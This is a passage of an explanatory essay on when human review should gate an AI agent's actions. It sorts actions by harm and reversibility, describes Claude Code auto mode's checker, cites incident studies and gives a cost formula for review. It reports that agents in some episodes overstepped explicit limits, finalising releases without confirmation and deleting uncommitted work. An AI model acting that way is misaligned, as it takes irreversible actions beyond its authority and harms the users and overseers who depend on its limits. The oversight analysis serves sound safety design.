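*T* = Σ *n*ᵢ*f*ᵢ*t*ᵢ

The company could sort its 600 actions by how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could undo it. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Group | Actions | What a person reviews | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
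| Low harm, easy to undo, such as draft notes | 480 | 5% afterwards, at 2 minutes each | 48 |
| Serious harm, easy to undo, such as edits to supplier records | 60 | The 10% that a program flags, at 5 minutes each | 30 |
| Low harm, hard to undo, such as routine emails | 45 | The 20% that a program flags, at 2 minutes each | 18 |
| Serious harm, hard to undo, such as payments | 15 | Every one beforehand, at 10 minutes each | 150 |
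| Total | 600 | | 246 |

The total falls from 20 hours to about four, even though each payment now gets five times as much attention. Only 30 actions a day wait for a person. However, a mistake in the first group has just a 5% chance of appearing in the sample, which is acceptable only because those mistakes are minor and someone can reverse them later.

Anthropic sorts actions in a similar way. Claude Code's auto mode lets an agent read files and edit those inside the project without going through the checker, since version control lets the user review and undo the edits. Commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the checker unless a specific rule already allows them. Cong and colleagues likewise suggest checking actions with outside effects before they run and checking a sample of the rest. Their audit took a median of 0.43 seconds and cost about $0.003 per action.

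The saving depends mostly on the size of the last group. If the company made 150 payments a day instead of 15, reviewing each for ten minutes would take 25 hours, more than the original queue. The company would then need standing approvals for small regular bills. Many coding teams have few actions that need this kind of review. Of 355,942 actions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, only 0.3% matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. At that rate, 600 actions would include about two. Their patterns didn't cover payments or emails, so the share could be much higher for an office agent.

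### Recover afterwards or block beforehand

One argument for fewer gates is that most mistakes do little lasting damage. In 90.5% of Tang and colleagues' 16,118 episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Gates would have interrupted a lot of good work to prevent those 11, and reviewers might have approved the harmful actions anyway. Backups and rollbacks also work against mistakes nobody thought to write a rule for, including reviewers' mistakes. On this view, a company should spend its money on restoring systems quickly.

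But these developers were usually present. Of the solutions recorded in the logs, 91% came after the developer objected, so recovery mostly depended on someone noticing the problem. The study also leaves out harm that nobody mentioned in the conversation, and its automated severity ratings matched the experts' only 64% of the time.

The argument for strict gates rests on the 11 remaining cases. In most of them, an agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalising a release without confirmation or deleting uncommitted work. A gate can detect and block such actions, and they are rare enough that blocking them hardly slows anyone down. A low average rate of harm across thousands of episodes does not help a company that has lost its only copy of a database. Anthropic promotes auto mode but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure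 themselves.

A rough calculation shows where each argument applies. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *r* the chance that a reviewer catches it, *L* the loss that nobody could recover, and *c* the cost of the review. A gate is worth having if

*prL* > *c*

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong and a ten-minute review costs $10. For the $48,000 invoice, a reviewer who catches half of all errors saves $24 on average, which is more than the review costs. A reviewer who catches only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's trial, saves about $6.50, which is less than the review costs. If a mistake in a draft note costs $20 to correct, even the better reviewer saves only one cent per review on average at the same error rate.

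The two arguments therefore mostly concern different actions, and a company can follow both. Actions that can move from one group to the other are harder to handle. An edit to a supplier's bank details is easy to undo in the morning, but if the company pays the supplier that afternoon, undoing the edit won't bring the money back. The payment gate has to check whether the details have changed and, if they have, require someone to confirm them before the payment goes out.
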